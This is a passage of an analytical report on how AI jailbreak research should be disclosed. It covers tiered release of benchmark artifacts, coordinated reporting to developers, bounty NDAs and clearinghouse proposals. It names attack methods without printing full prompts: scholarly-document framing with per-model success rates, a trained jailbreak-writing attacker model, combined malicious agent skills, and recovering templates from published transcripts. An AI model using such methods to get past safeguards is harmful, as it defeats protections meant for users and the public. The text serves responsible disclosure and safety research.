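Critics of withholding can object that vague descriptions of methods hide poor research. Outsiders who know only the general category of an attack cannot tell whether the testers carried it out well, and badly executed attacks make every tested system look safer than it is.

MLCommons has tried to meet this objection by withholding the attacks but being precise about the rest of its benchmark. MLCommons (2026) criticised earlier jailbreak tests for using informal collections of attacks and for grouping them by outcome rather than by how they work. Its published taxonomy has fixed rules that assign each attack to exactly one mechanism. Maple and colleagues also state that version 1.0 includes at least one mechanism from each of the eight categories, but not all seventeen mechanisms. They published their judge's error rates, which were worse than they had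 aimed for.

They even reported a mistake that no outsider could have found. One attack used Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, to help write its prompts, and that model was also one of the eight they tested. The attack may have worked unusually well on that model and made it look less safe than it is.

Maple and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. The attack supplied about one in eleven of the model's responses under attack. If a share R of all those responses was unsafe, including every response to this attack, leaving the attack out would lower the unsafe share by (1 − R)/10, to (11R − 1)/10. If R were 30%, the true figure could be as low as 23%. They concluded that the model's grade would stay the same.

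A group trying to conceal weak work would probably not have volunteered this, which counts in MLCommons's favour. But the episode also shows that secrecy makes errors harder to catch. Outsiders could find HarmBench's errors because they had the files, whereas only someone with access to the secret attacks could have noticed the overlap with Qwen. If MLCommons had missed it, the error would probably have stayed in the results.

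Outsiders also cannot judge the quality of the attacks. Poor implementation is another possible reason Maple and colleagues failed to reproduce some published success rates, and a reader would need the code to rule it out.

Maple and colleagues propose several ways to check claims about attacks without publishing them, including confidential appendices, secure stores of evidence and third-party verification. Researchers could also deposit dated copies of their findings to prove later what they found and when. The objection that others can't check unpublished attacks is hardest to answer for someone like Owiredu-Ashley, who works independently and has no institution to hold the evidence or appoint reviewers.

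MLCommons has such an institution but has only begun to use it. Maple and colleagues write that verification should not depend on developers' assurances alone, and the same applies to the assurances of benchmark makers. The only review of the attack code that they report came from one of MLCommons's own members, which they do not name.

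## The case for releasing in tiers

Supporters of tiered release decide separately about each part of a benchmark that can be released on its own, such as a taxonomy of attacks or a program that writes new ones. The taxonomy carries much less risk than the program, so a single decision covering both will either give attackers the program or withhold the taxonomy for no good reason.

Groups on both sides of the argument already publish some material and hold back some. Zou and colleagues published their code but avoided printing whole attack strings, and Maple and colleagues published their taxonomy but withheld their templates. Tiered release goes further by adding a class of recipients between the general public and the people the benchmark's makers select. Its main attraction is that an independent researcher can apply for the sensitive material, accept conditions and check the published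 results against it.

Results from *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) suggest that only a small part of a benchmark may need the strictest treatment. *BioDisclose* contains 24 scenarios of biomedical misuse, each worded in 20 ways that disguise the request, for instance as part of a scholarly document. Zhu, Liu and Gu sent the resulting 480 prompts to five systems, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. A program graded the 2,400 responses on a four-level scale: refusal, general concepts, partial technical detail, or a complete procedure.

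Based on their percentages, about 1,534 responses were refusals or general answers, 809 gave partial detail and 57 gave a complete procedure. Zhu, Liu and Gu would generally share the first group after routine screening, redact the second where necessary and keep the third out of any unrestricted release. If the team had published everything, 57 apparently complete procedures would have gone online, though it did not test whether they would work. Withholding everything would have hidden the refusals and general answers, nearly two-thirds of the total, to keep the most dangerous 2% from the public.

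### Building a tiered policy

A full policy takes eight steps. Few groups publish an account of all of them.

1. List every artifact. The list should include by-products such as conversation logs, human labels, instructions for the judge and any model trained to write attacks. A careful inventory would catch problems like the attack prompts recorded in Owiredu-Ashley's logs.
2. Rate each artifact for the harm someone could do with it and for its value to research. The comparison that Zhu, Liu and Gu use is between an artifact's scientific value and the additional risk of misuse from distributing it more widely. Material that attackers can already find elsewhere therefore gets a lower rating for risk.
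3. Assign each artifact to a tier. Three are usually enough: public, gated (open to anyone who meets stated conditions) and restricted (open only to particular recipients, such as an auditor or the developer of a failing system). A group may also keep a few items entirely to itself.
4. Redact. If an artifact is too dangerous to publish whole, a version with placeholders may still be useful. The redacted version is a new artifact and needs its own rating.
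5. Set the conditions of access. Applicants might have to state their purpose, show how they will store the data, and promise not to pass it on.
6. Name the person or committee who approves applications, with a deadline for answering them. It helps if at least one member did not build the benchmark, since the builders have an interest in who checks their work.
7. Set a review date. An attack may stop working, or a newer model may give more dangerous answers to it.
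8. Plan for a leak. The group should know in advance which developers it will warn and which test items it will retire, because a leaked prompt is both a risk and a poor test.

When a rating is uncertain, a group should start with the stricter tier and relax the restrictions later, because it cannot take back what it has published.

### Seven policies compared

Schwarz (2025) releases the material behind *Unvalidated Trust* in two tiers. The paper catalogues 41 ways an AI system can come to treat untrusted text as if it had authority. Schwarz, an independent researcher, tested most of them on four models, including GPT-4o. The public gets his test procedure, scoring rules, summary figures and sanitised prompts. Peer reviewers and the affected companies can get the full transcripts in confidence. He can also give them a cryptographic commitment, which lets them check whether anyone has altered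 the archive.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, trained two language models against each other: an attacker that rewrites harmful requests as jailbreaks and a defender that resists them. The team is releasing the defender but not the attacker. Their results support withholding the attacker. On 600 harmful requests, it averaged a success rate of 67.7% against four models it had not trained against, compared with 33.5% for the same model before this training. The difference roughly measures what the attacker's weights would add for someone who already had an ordinary open model. The team also collected successful attacks in an archive and will publish a version without the operational details. Anyone who wants the full archive must sign an agreement not to misuse it.

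*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents 213 test cases for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using add-on packages called skills. In each case, several altered skills look harmless individually but cause harm when an agent uses them together. The team describes giving the operators of skill marketplaces time to respond and redacting the sensitive parts of the public version. It released no benchmark data when it submitted the paper, but promised to distribute the cases with the final version under an agreement that forbids redistribution and commercial reuse.

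Three other collections have simpler arrangements. SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, has a gated dataset. 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for paying people who report flaws in AI systems, provides full prompts for some of the jailbreaks in its corpus but only descriptive metadata for most. MLCommons divides the 24,000 prompts of AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, into a public demonstration set, a practice set available on request and a hidden official set.

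| Source | Artifact | Tier | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Procedure, scoring rules, summary figures, sanitised prompts | Public | None | Schwarz |
| Schwarz | Full transcripts | Restricted | Recipient is a peer reviewer or affected company; no redistribution | Schwarz |
| Zhu, Liu and Gu | Redacted templates, grading rubric, code, overall results | Public | None | The team |
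| Zhu, Liu and Gu | Full high-risk prompts, scenario details, most severe responses | Restricted | Stated purpose, data-handling plan and affiliation; no redistribution | No named approver |
| Yu and colleagues | Defender model, code, sanitised archive | Public | None | The team |
| Yu and colleagues | Full archive of attacks | Gated | Non-misuse agreement | No named approver |
| Yu and colleagues | Attacker model | Withheld | No route to access | The team |
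| Zhu, Lyu and colleagues | 213 test cases | Gated | No redistribution or commercial reuse | No named approver |
| SORRY-Bench | Dataset of unsafe requests | Gated | Applicant meets the terms of access | Its developers |
| 0DIN | Metadata on jailbreaks | Released for most records | Varies by record | 0DIN |
| 0DIN | Full jailbreak prompts | Released for some records | Varies by record | 0DIN |
| AILuminate | Demonstration prompts | Public | None | MLCommons |
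| AILuminate | Practice prompts | Gated | Request to MLCommons | MLCommons |
| AILuminate | Official prompts | Hidden | Kept for official tests | MLCommons |

The last column is the weakest part of these policies. In three cases where outsiders can apply for dangerous material, the team sets conditions without saying who will judge whether an applicant meets them. Zhu, Liu and Gu are the most specific about what applicants must provide, but they write only that the restricted materials "may be provided". Schwarz is clearer about who qualifies, but his rule excludes the independent researchers whom tiers are supposed to help. Researchers who want to check his results have no advertised way to ask for the transcripts unless they are reviewing the paper or work for an affected company.

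The table also mixes policies with different aims. Schwarz shares his most sensitive material with the developers of failing systems so they can fix them, while MLCommons hides AILuminate's official prompts from developers to prevent contamination. A group that worries about both misuse and contamination needs to rate its artifacts separately for each risk, and may need to exclude different people for each.

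Exact descriptions of the artifacts matter too. Yu and colleagues say in their list of safeguards that they will release the "training code", but in their conference checklist they promise only the code for training the defender. The first description could also include the code that trains the attacker. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues promise controlled access to their benchmark, but the first page of their paper gives a public GitHub address for code and data. That address may hold only redacted material, but readers cannot tell from these statements which artifacts are public.

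A smaller oddity of this kind is that Schwarz's restricted set includes a key matching models to the companies that provide them. Restricting the key protects nothing, since his public paper names every model he tested and almost anyone can look up which company makes a model such as GPT-4o.

### A worked example

Suppose a group has built a benchmark with five artifacts:

- a taxonomy of attack types
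- 200 seed prompts of the form "Explain how to [harmful act]"
- 10 templates of the form "[framing text] [harmful request] [closing text]"
- code that generates new templates
- 2,000 transcripts, one for each pairing of a seed with a template, all from a single model

The group rates each artifact from 0 to 3 on five scales. Severity is how bad the resulting harm could be. Transfer is how well the artifact works against other models, and scalability is how easily someone could use it for many requests. The fourth scale, patchability, runs backwards here, so that 3 means developers would find the weakness very hard to fix. Research value is how much other researchers could do with the artifact. The group then calculates:

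score = severity + transfer + scalability + difficulty of patching − research value

Artifacts that score 4 or less are public, those that score 5 to 7 are gated, and those that score 8 or more are restricted. These ratings and cut-offs are invented for illustration, and none of the groups above uses this formula.

| Artifact | Severity | Transfer | Scalability | Difficulty of patching | Research value | Score | Tier |
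|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | Public |
| 200 seed prompts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 | Public |
| 10 templates | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Gated |
| Generating code | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Restricted |
| 2,000 transcripts | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 | Restricted |

The templates get a low score for difficulty of patching because a developer can train a model to resist ten fixed wordings. The code gets the highest score because it can generate new wordings. Each transcript contains a complete attack prompt, so the transcripts have the same ratings for transfer and scalability as the templates. They are more severe because some also contain [harmful instructions], which stay useful to an attacker after the model is fixed.

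The group can still publish a table from the transcripts that omits the attack prompts and responses and keeps only the seed number, the template number and the judge's verdict. The table scores 0 on each of the four risks and 2 for research value, for a total of −2, and goes into the public tier. Outsiders can use it to recompute the attack success rate for each template, but they need to apply for the full transcripts to check whether the judge's verdicts were right.

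Six months later, the group retests the templates and finds that they no longer work on any other model in use, including open models that people run themselves. The transfer rating falls from 2 to 0 and the score from 6 to 4, and the templates become public.

The same retest also lowers the transcripts' score from 9 to 7, which moves them from restricted to gated. The group may not want this, because the [harmful instructions] are as dangerous as before. The formula lets a low transfer rating offset a high severity rating. One remedy is a rule that anything with a severity of 3 stays restricted whatever its total score. A group that judges by the worst realistic harm, as MLCommons does for its jailbreak benchmark, would probably want such a rule.

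### Are the tiers arbitrary?

The example also shows why critics find tiers arbitrary. The generating code scores exactly 8, which is the cut-off. If a reviewer had rated its transfer at 2 instead of 3, it would have gone in the gated tier, where many more people could get it. Nothing about the code shows that the cut-off should be 8 rather than 7.

Researchers treat similar artifacts differently. Yu and colleagues withhold the model they trained to write jailbreaks, and so do Wu and colleagues, but Owiredu-Ashley listed his among his releases. Some of the variation makes sense, since a template for drawing out biological procedures may deserve more caution than one for drawing out insults. The variation is harder to explain for attacker models that can rewrite many kinds of harmful request.

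Some ratings are less subjective than they look. A group can measure transfer by running its attacks on other models, as Yu and colleagues did, and scalability by trying each template with many seeds. With a clear rubric, people can also agree on how much a response reveals. Two annotators who independently graded 250 of the BioDisclose responses reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

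That agreement is only limited support for tiers, because the annotators judged what a text contained, not how much harm its release would do or how much researchers would gain from it. Those two judgements influence the tier most, and there is no comparable evidence that people agree about them.

Mistakes in rating may matter more than the exact cut-offs. The BioDisclose grading program missed about 9% of the responses that annotators' final labels identified as containing partial detail or a complete procedure. A team that relied on the program's labels alone would mark those responses for open release. The routine screening that Zhu, Liu and Gu propose might catch them, but only if a competent person reads responses that the program has marked as safe. The team would also redact some responses unnecessarily, because about 15% of those the program flagged as detailed did not deserve the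 label.

The objection is right about borderline cases, but it applies equally to a single decision about the whole benchmark, which also needs a cut-off, usually an unstated one. A group can limit the problem by having two people rate each artifact separately, using the stricter tier when they disagree, and publishing the ratings with reasons. An outsider who thinks the code's transfer rating is too high could then run a test and ask for a change.

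### Can readers piece the redacted parts together?

Rating artifacts one at a time can miss the risk of combining them. In the invented benchmark, the seeds are public and the templates are gated. If the group published even one complete attack prompt, a reader could remove the known seed to recover the template. Each template appears in 200 of the 2,000 transcripts, so publishing only the transcripts in which the model refused would still reveal all ten templates. A group should therefore restrict each artifact at least as tightly as anything a reader could recover by combining it with public material.

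A subtler version of the problem affects the 809 BioDisclose responses with partial detail. They come from 24 scenarios, an average of about 34 per scenario. No single response contains a complete procedure, but different systems may have revealed different parts, and someone who collected all the responses to one scenario might be able to assemble the whole. Zhu, Liu and Gu themselves warn that partial information may become useful when combined with other knowledge.

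They could also help prevent this by using their list of five critical details for each scenario, which would make an answer more useful to someone carrying out the harmful task. Before releasing any responses with partial detail, a reviewer could check which of the five appear across all the responses for that scenario, and redact until too few remain to be useful. Checking each response separately would not be enough. The safety scanners in the tests by Zhu, Lyu and colleagues approved skills one by one, and failed for much the same reason.

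Placeholders raise a different problem, because readers may be able to fill them in. When a model in Schwarz's tests wrote something resembling malicious code, he replaced details such as file paths and system commands with neutral labels. He kept the order of the steps because it demonstrates the weakness. A competent programmer could probably supply many of the missing details from ordinary documentation. The redaction mainly stops people who could not have written the code themselves, though they may also gain the most from a finished version.

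In BioDisclose, the missing details are harder to supply because they are specialised biological knowledge. But the redacted templates still show how to frame a request, and an attacker can replace the placeholder with their own harmful aim, so the redaction hides the content of the requests much better than the framing. The framing that worked best on average, presenting the request as part of a scholarly document, drew detailed or complete answers from Claude Sonnet 5 in 13.3% of cases and from Qwen 3.7 Max in 75.0%. Publishing the templates probably adds only modest risk because this kind of framing was already well known, but a team that had invented a new technique could not rely on the same method of redaction.

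Readers may also be able to rebuild a withheld artifact from its description. Yu and colleagues withhold their attacker's weights but publish detailed pseudocode and training settings. They started from models anyone can download, used requests from a public collection, and trained on a single machine with eight high-end processors. As with Wu and colleagues' prompt generator, a capable team could probably build a similar attacker, especially if the released code covers the attacker as well as the defender.

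Leaving out the attacker's training code would make that harder, but it would also hinder other researchers. The method trains the two models in turn, with the defender learning from whatever the attacker has just produced, so anyone who wants to repeat the defender's training needs an attacker too. The attacker model is the most dangerous artifact to release, but independent researchers need it to check the main result, and the team offers no gated access to it. Giving a few qualified researchers supervised access would fit a tiered release better than withholding the model from everyone.

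Before publishing, a group can test its redactions by giving the files it plans to publish to a capable colleague who has not seen the restricted material, and asking them to recover as much of it as they can in a fixed time. The test would find simple mistakes, such as a template that anyone can recover by subtraction, but it would not show what a determined attacker could do with months to spare. None of the release policies of Schwarz, Yu and colleagues or the two Zhu teams mentions such a test.

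## Reporting jailbreaks to developers under a time limit or a lasting NDA

Even when an evaluation group redacts an attack before publication, the developer needs the full version to repair the affected system. The group therefore has to decide how to share it with the developer and how long to keep the attack confidential afterwards.

In software security, researchers who report a flaw usually keep it secret only for a limited time. OpenAI and Anthropic set stricter terms for one of the most dangerous kinds of jailbreak, which gets a model to help with biological weapons. They pay for these jailbreaks only if the researcher has signed an NDA, and Anthropic's NDA applies even after the company has fixed the problem.

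### From first test to publication

Coordinated disclosure of a jailbreak has seven steps:

1. The group records which system it tested and when, how to reproduce the jailbreak, and how often it works.
2. It notifies every vendor with an affected system.
3. Each vendor reproduces the jailbreak and decides how urgent it is, which security teams call triage.
4. The vendors change their models or filters.
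5. The group tests the systems again.
6. Everyone keeps the details private until an agreed date.
7. The group publishes.

CERT/CC took two jailbreaks through most of this process in 2025. David Kuzsmar had reported one and Jacob Liddle the other. Both jailbreaks worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the first affected eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the second affected seven of those eight.

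CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X, whose chatbot is Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond, Meta 38 and X 17. CERT/CC lists no notification date for Microsoft, whose Copilot was among the affected products.

It is hard to tell what the companies repaired. CERT/CC writes that various vendors sent statements and changed their services, but it recorded receiving no statement from six of the seven companies. The only reply it published came from DeepSeek, which considered the problem an ordinary jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak.

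The public notice describes each method in a few sentences and includes no complete attack prompt. As with Owiredu-Ashley's pretexts, though, a short description may be nearly enough to rebuild the attack. The CERT Coordination Center considered these jailbreaks low in severity on their own, which made publication easier to justify. A similar notice about a universal jailbreak for biological weapons would be much harder to justify.

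### Where the process breaks down

Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model. Claude, for instance, is available on a website, through an API and inside other companies' products. But most of the reporting forms examined in the paper have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

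Some evidence of a jailbreak is dangerous or illegal to send. The harmful answer itself is the best proof that a weapons jailbreak works, but a careful reporter will redact it. If the output is child sexual abuse material, even possessing it may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found guidance on this in only one of 12 reporting systems.

Notifying every affected vendor is difficult because the finder has to identify them, often by trying the jailbreak on one company's system after another. Even then, the finder will probably miss firms that have built products on the affected models and anyone running a copy of an affected open model.

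Vendors may then disagree about whether there is anything to fix, as DeepSeek did. They may also not know whether the finder has already published the jailbreak or is about to, which matters for triage. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about this.

An evaluation group that sends a developer all of its successful prompts has none left to test the repair with. If 20 prompts built from one template broke a model, the group could send ten and keep the other ten. If the repaired model refuses the first ten but still answers the rest, the developer has probably blocked particular wordings without fixing the weakness. The developer may reasonably complain, though, that it has incomplete information.

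The embargo is the hardest step to adapt. If several vendors need to fix the same jailbreak and there is no deadline, everyone waits for the slowest one. With open weights, a complete fix may never come, but publishing at a fixed deadline exposes the people who rely on old copies. A group can reduce the danger by publishing only its results and the general type of attack, so it should decide how much to publish separately from when.

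### Finding someone to report to

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most jailbreak reports never get as far as a dispute over an embargo. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for reporting problems with its models. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has personal contacts at many developers but still describes uneven treatment from them. He says companies listen, but they dispute how severe the findings are and set their own timetables for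 repairs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help people sue them. Legal scholars have warned about this incentive, and OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. This is only evidence of a motive, and having too few staff to handle reports would explain the silence equally well.

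Google considers a reward programme the wrong format for jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* explains that the company wants people to report them through the feedback tools inside its products, with details of the model and the context. These details could provide some of the information that other companies' forms don't collect. But when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools, they found a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither had a place to describe a jailbreak method or gave any assurance that someone would act on the report.

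Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports by email, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go slightly too far, in its case, when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. But Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives one address, and the May 2026 rules of its software bounty on HackerOne give another. There are also separate programmes for biology and cyber jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues found that this kind of duplication confuses even experienced researchers, many of whom did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes.

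### The legal risk of testing

Researchers may break a company's rules just by looking for jailbreaks to report. In 2024, the standard terms of service for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not let outsiders jailbreak the systems, even to assess threats to national security, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). A company could close the account of a researcher who did so or take legal action.

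*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow established disclosure practice (a legal safe harbor), and not to close those people's accounts (a technical safe harbor). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. The paper also reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none protected outside research comprehensively.

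A researcher's protection depends on who decides what counts as good faith. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would no longer decide this at their sole discretion, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. Two years later, Anthropic still offers safe harbor in its software bounty to people who, "in our sole determination", have made a good-faith effort. The bounty also excludes jailbreaks, so someone who emails a jailbreak to the company can't be sure that the safe harbor applies.

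Developers have reason to want some discretion, since an attacker caught extracting weapons instructions could claim to be doing research. Longpre and Appel offer a reasonable compromise in which the company publishes rules for testers and promises not to take legal action without evidence that someone broke them. An attacker could still lie about their purpose, but would have to follow the rules to be protected.

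### What reporters may say afterwards

Researchers who report a jailbreak through one of the bounties usually give up the right to publish it. The terms differ sharply between programmes.

| Programme | Who can report | Reward | What the reporter may publish | Can they warn other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology (terms of March 2026) | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they took part | Apparently only with Anthropic's consent |
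| OpenAI, biology (terms of April and July 2026) | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 | Nothing that the NDA covers, including their findings | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 (summer 2026) | Anyone | None | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic | Yes |

Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants may not disclose any jailbreak without permission, "even resolved ones". They also may not reveal the test questions, information about the models, or details of the filters. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish the data participants submit, without owing them anything further.

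OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme in July and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants still have to sign an NDA. The July announcement does not describe what the NDA covers, but the one for the April round covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

These terms make the bounties a poor fit for a group that plans to publish a benchmark. If the group submits its best jailbreak to OpenAI, the success rate it measured might count as a finding it can no longer report. A group that wants both the reward and the right to publish its results needs written permission before submitting anything.

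Anthropic confirms it has a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, but its announcement does not give the disclosure terms. The terms in the table come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They attribute the programme's openness to outside pressure, because the United States government reportedly got the model suspended over its cyber capabilities. Anthropic has accepted most of the terms for cyber jailbreaks that researchers want for biological ones.

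Anthropic loosened another confidentiality rule in May 2026. Companies in its Project Glasswing use its Mythos model to find software flaws, and they previously had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that they may now share findings with regulators, other companies and the public if they follow responsible disclosure standards. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* explains that this lets JPMorganChase warn smaller banks about flaws in software they all use. There is a similar case for letting a researcher warn Google about a jailbreak that also works on Gemini.

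### Why developers want confidentiality

The simplest argument for an NDA is that publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help someone do serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object to NDAs that keep researchers silent after the fix or prevent them from warning governments or other affected companies.

Bounties also need some confidentiality. Anthropic gives participants its harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the model with its current filters. If someone published the questions, Anthropic would need new ones, and an attacker might learn which details the company considers dangerous. These are good reasons to keep the questions secret permanently, but weaker reasons to stop a researcher from discussing a jailbreak they devised and the company has fixed.

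Developers can reply that publishing the original jailbreak, even after a fix, gives attackers a good starting point for a reworded version. Google's view that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix supports this reply, and is a reason to be wary of deadlines as short as those for software flaws. It is a poor reason not to have a proper way to receive reports, since developers also need to know about jailbreaks to do long-term work on them.

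Supporters of a time limit and supporters of a lasting NDA disagree less than they seem to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let an NDA cover full prompts and harmful outputs indefinitely. Researchers could describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would keep nearly everything an attacker could reuse secret, though someone would have to judge how general the description should be. Anthropic alone makes that judgement under its current terms for biology.

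Very strict terms are also risky, because a researcher who refuses to sign can post the jailbreak on social media, and many do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell jailbreaks on a black market. Higher rewards make such sales less tempting but do little for an academic whose career depends on publishing.

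### Developers grading reports on their own systems

The companies also decide how serious a report is. Anthropic pays according to an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and applies it at its "sole criteria and discretion". A developer has reasons to grade harshly, because a low grade means a smaller payment and a successful universal jailbreak undermines its claims about safety.

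These incentives are real, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no examples of a company knowingly marking down a serious report. They say from experience that developers dispute severity, but this could equally happen because a researcher overestimates how useful a chatbot's chemistry is. Without the rubric, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer underrated the report or the researcher overrated it.

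Under one proposal, companies would publish rubrics detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company's leadership could overrule the expert, but would have to sign off on the decision and include it in published statistics. A very detailed biological rubric might work as an answer key, but a company could avoid this by publishing general levels, like the four in BioDisclose, and keeping the correct answers private. For cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic has already published a draft severity scale, developed with other companies.

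### Sending one report to everyone affected

The FLARE-AI project has built a shared reporting form. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing systems and identified five problems:

- Researchers struggle to find the right channel.
- Each system accepts different kinds of flaw and classifies them differently.
- Forms ask for inconsistent information, from 7 fields to 53.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on to others who are affected.
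- There is little guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, eight had some coordination between organisations, and nine allowed public disclosure. The last figure overstates how open jailbreak reporting is because it includes, for example, Google's reward programme, which does not accept jailbreaks.

With FLARE-AI, a reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the reporter gets advice on the proper authorities and the report goes no further. Otherwise the reporter fills in six to 30 fields and gets a report in a standard machine-readable format. They can download it without giving their name, then choose who should receive it.

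Researchers can report jailbreaks to CERT/CC through VINCE, the system it uses for software flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public identifier and publish a notice, like the one for the 2025 jailbreaks.

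FLARE-AI makes notification easier but leaves most of the other problems to the recipients. It does not oblige a developer to reply, settle how serious a jailbreak is or set a date for publication. Sending an unfixed jailbreak to many organisations also increases the chance of a leak. The form preselects suggested recipients, which can include incident databases as well as developers, so a cautious reporter should check the list before sending anything dangerous. Longpre and colleagues do not store reports centrally, which reduces the risk of attackers stealing them all at once.

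Some developers can share jailbreaks with each other through the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing that the Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement that lets members tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and gives jailbreaks as an example.

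Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and that this has helped them improve safety. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the Forum itself, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. Sharing is voluntary, and Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer protections to encourage it. The agreement also leaves out some important companies. Of the eight whose products appear in the 2025 CERT/CC notice, DeepSeek, Mistral and X were not members.

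### A third-party clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would accept reports all year from outside researchers and users, after checking their identities. It would grade every report against one rubric, with help from outside specialists. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share fixes. After the embargo, it would pay and credit the researcher, support publication, and release statistics on each model's jailbreaks and how long they took to fix.

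Longpre and Appel had proposed a similar Disclosure Coordination Center for AI flaws of all kinds. It would set the length of the embargo for sensitive flaws and handle companies' requests for more time. This would be an improvement on the bounties, where the company that wants more time also decides whether to allow it.

A clearinghouse would have weaknesses too. Checking identities would keep out some attackers, but also researchers who report anonymously because they fear losing their accounts. A central collection of unfixed jailbreaks would be very valuable to anyone who stole it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating developers to fund the rewards, which would give those developers some influence over the organisation that grades them.

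None of this was fully working by the summer of 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) launched FLARE-AI on 1 July, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described it as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part. The launch announcement has no figures for reports received or flaws fixed, and Longpre and colleagues leave measuring FLARE-AI's effect on reporting to future research.

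### What evidence would settle the dispute

Project Zero could defend its deadlines by counting how many flaws vendors fixed in time. A comparable record for jailbreaks would need to include the date of each report, when each affected developer learned of the jailbreak and when they fixed it, and whether the fix still worked when retested with new wordings. Developers could publish the totals without revealing any prompts.

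The case for lasting NDAs would be stronger if companies that use them received more serious jailbreaks than other companies and fixed them at least as quickly. It would also help to know how often different people report the same jailbreak, because secrecy is worth more when nobody else finds it. If several researchers find it independently within a few weeks, attackers can probably find it too, and keeping it secret for years protects very little.

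Supporters of time limits would need to show that developers act faster under a deadline, as software vendors did, and that publishing an attack after a fix does not lead to many successful variants. A group could test the second point by trying new variants on the repaired systems before publication and again a few months later.

Anthropic is well placed to provide some of this evidence, because it runs a confidential programme for biology jailbreaks and a more open one for cyber jailbreaks. Comparing the two directly would be unreliable, since only the biology programme pays and they need different expertise. Anthropic could learn more by randomly choosing some prospective biology participants and allowing them to publish a general account of their jailbreak six months after it is fixed. It could then compare how many people sign up under each set of terms and what they report.

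## Whether published attacks help attackers more than defenders

People who embargo a jailbreak or keep a template private assume that publication would help attackers more than defenders, while supporters of open release assume the opposite. Each side can be right about some attacks, depending on who already has the attack, who could use it, and how soon someone can block it.

### When publication favours defence

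In 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but at first declined to release it in full, because people might use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Critics objected with arguments from computer security, and two master's students rebuilt and published a version of the model to show that withholding it was futile. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) replied that the security arguments suit software flaws, which a vendor can often patch within weeks, but may not suit AI.

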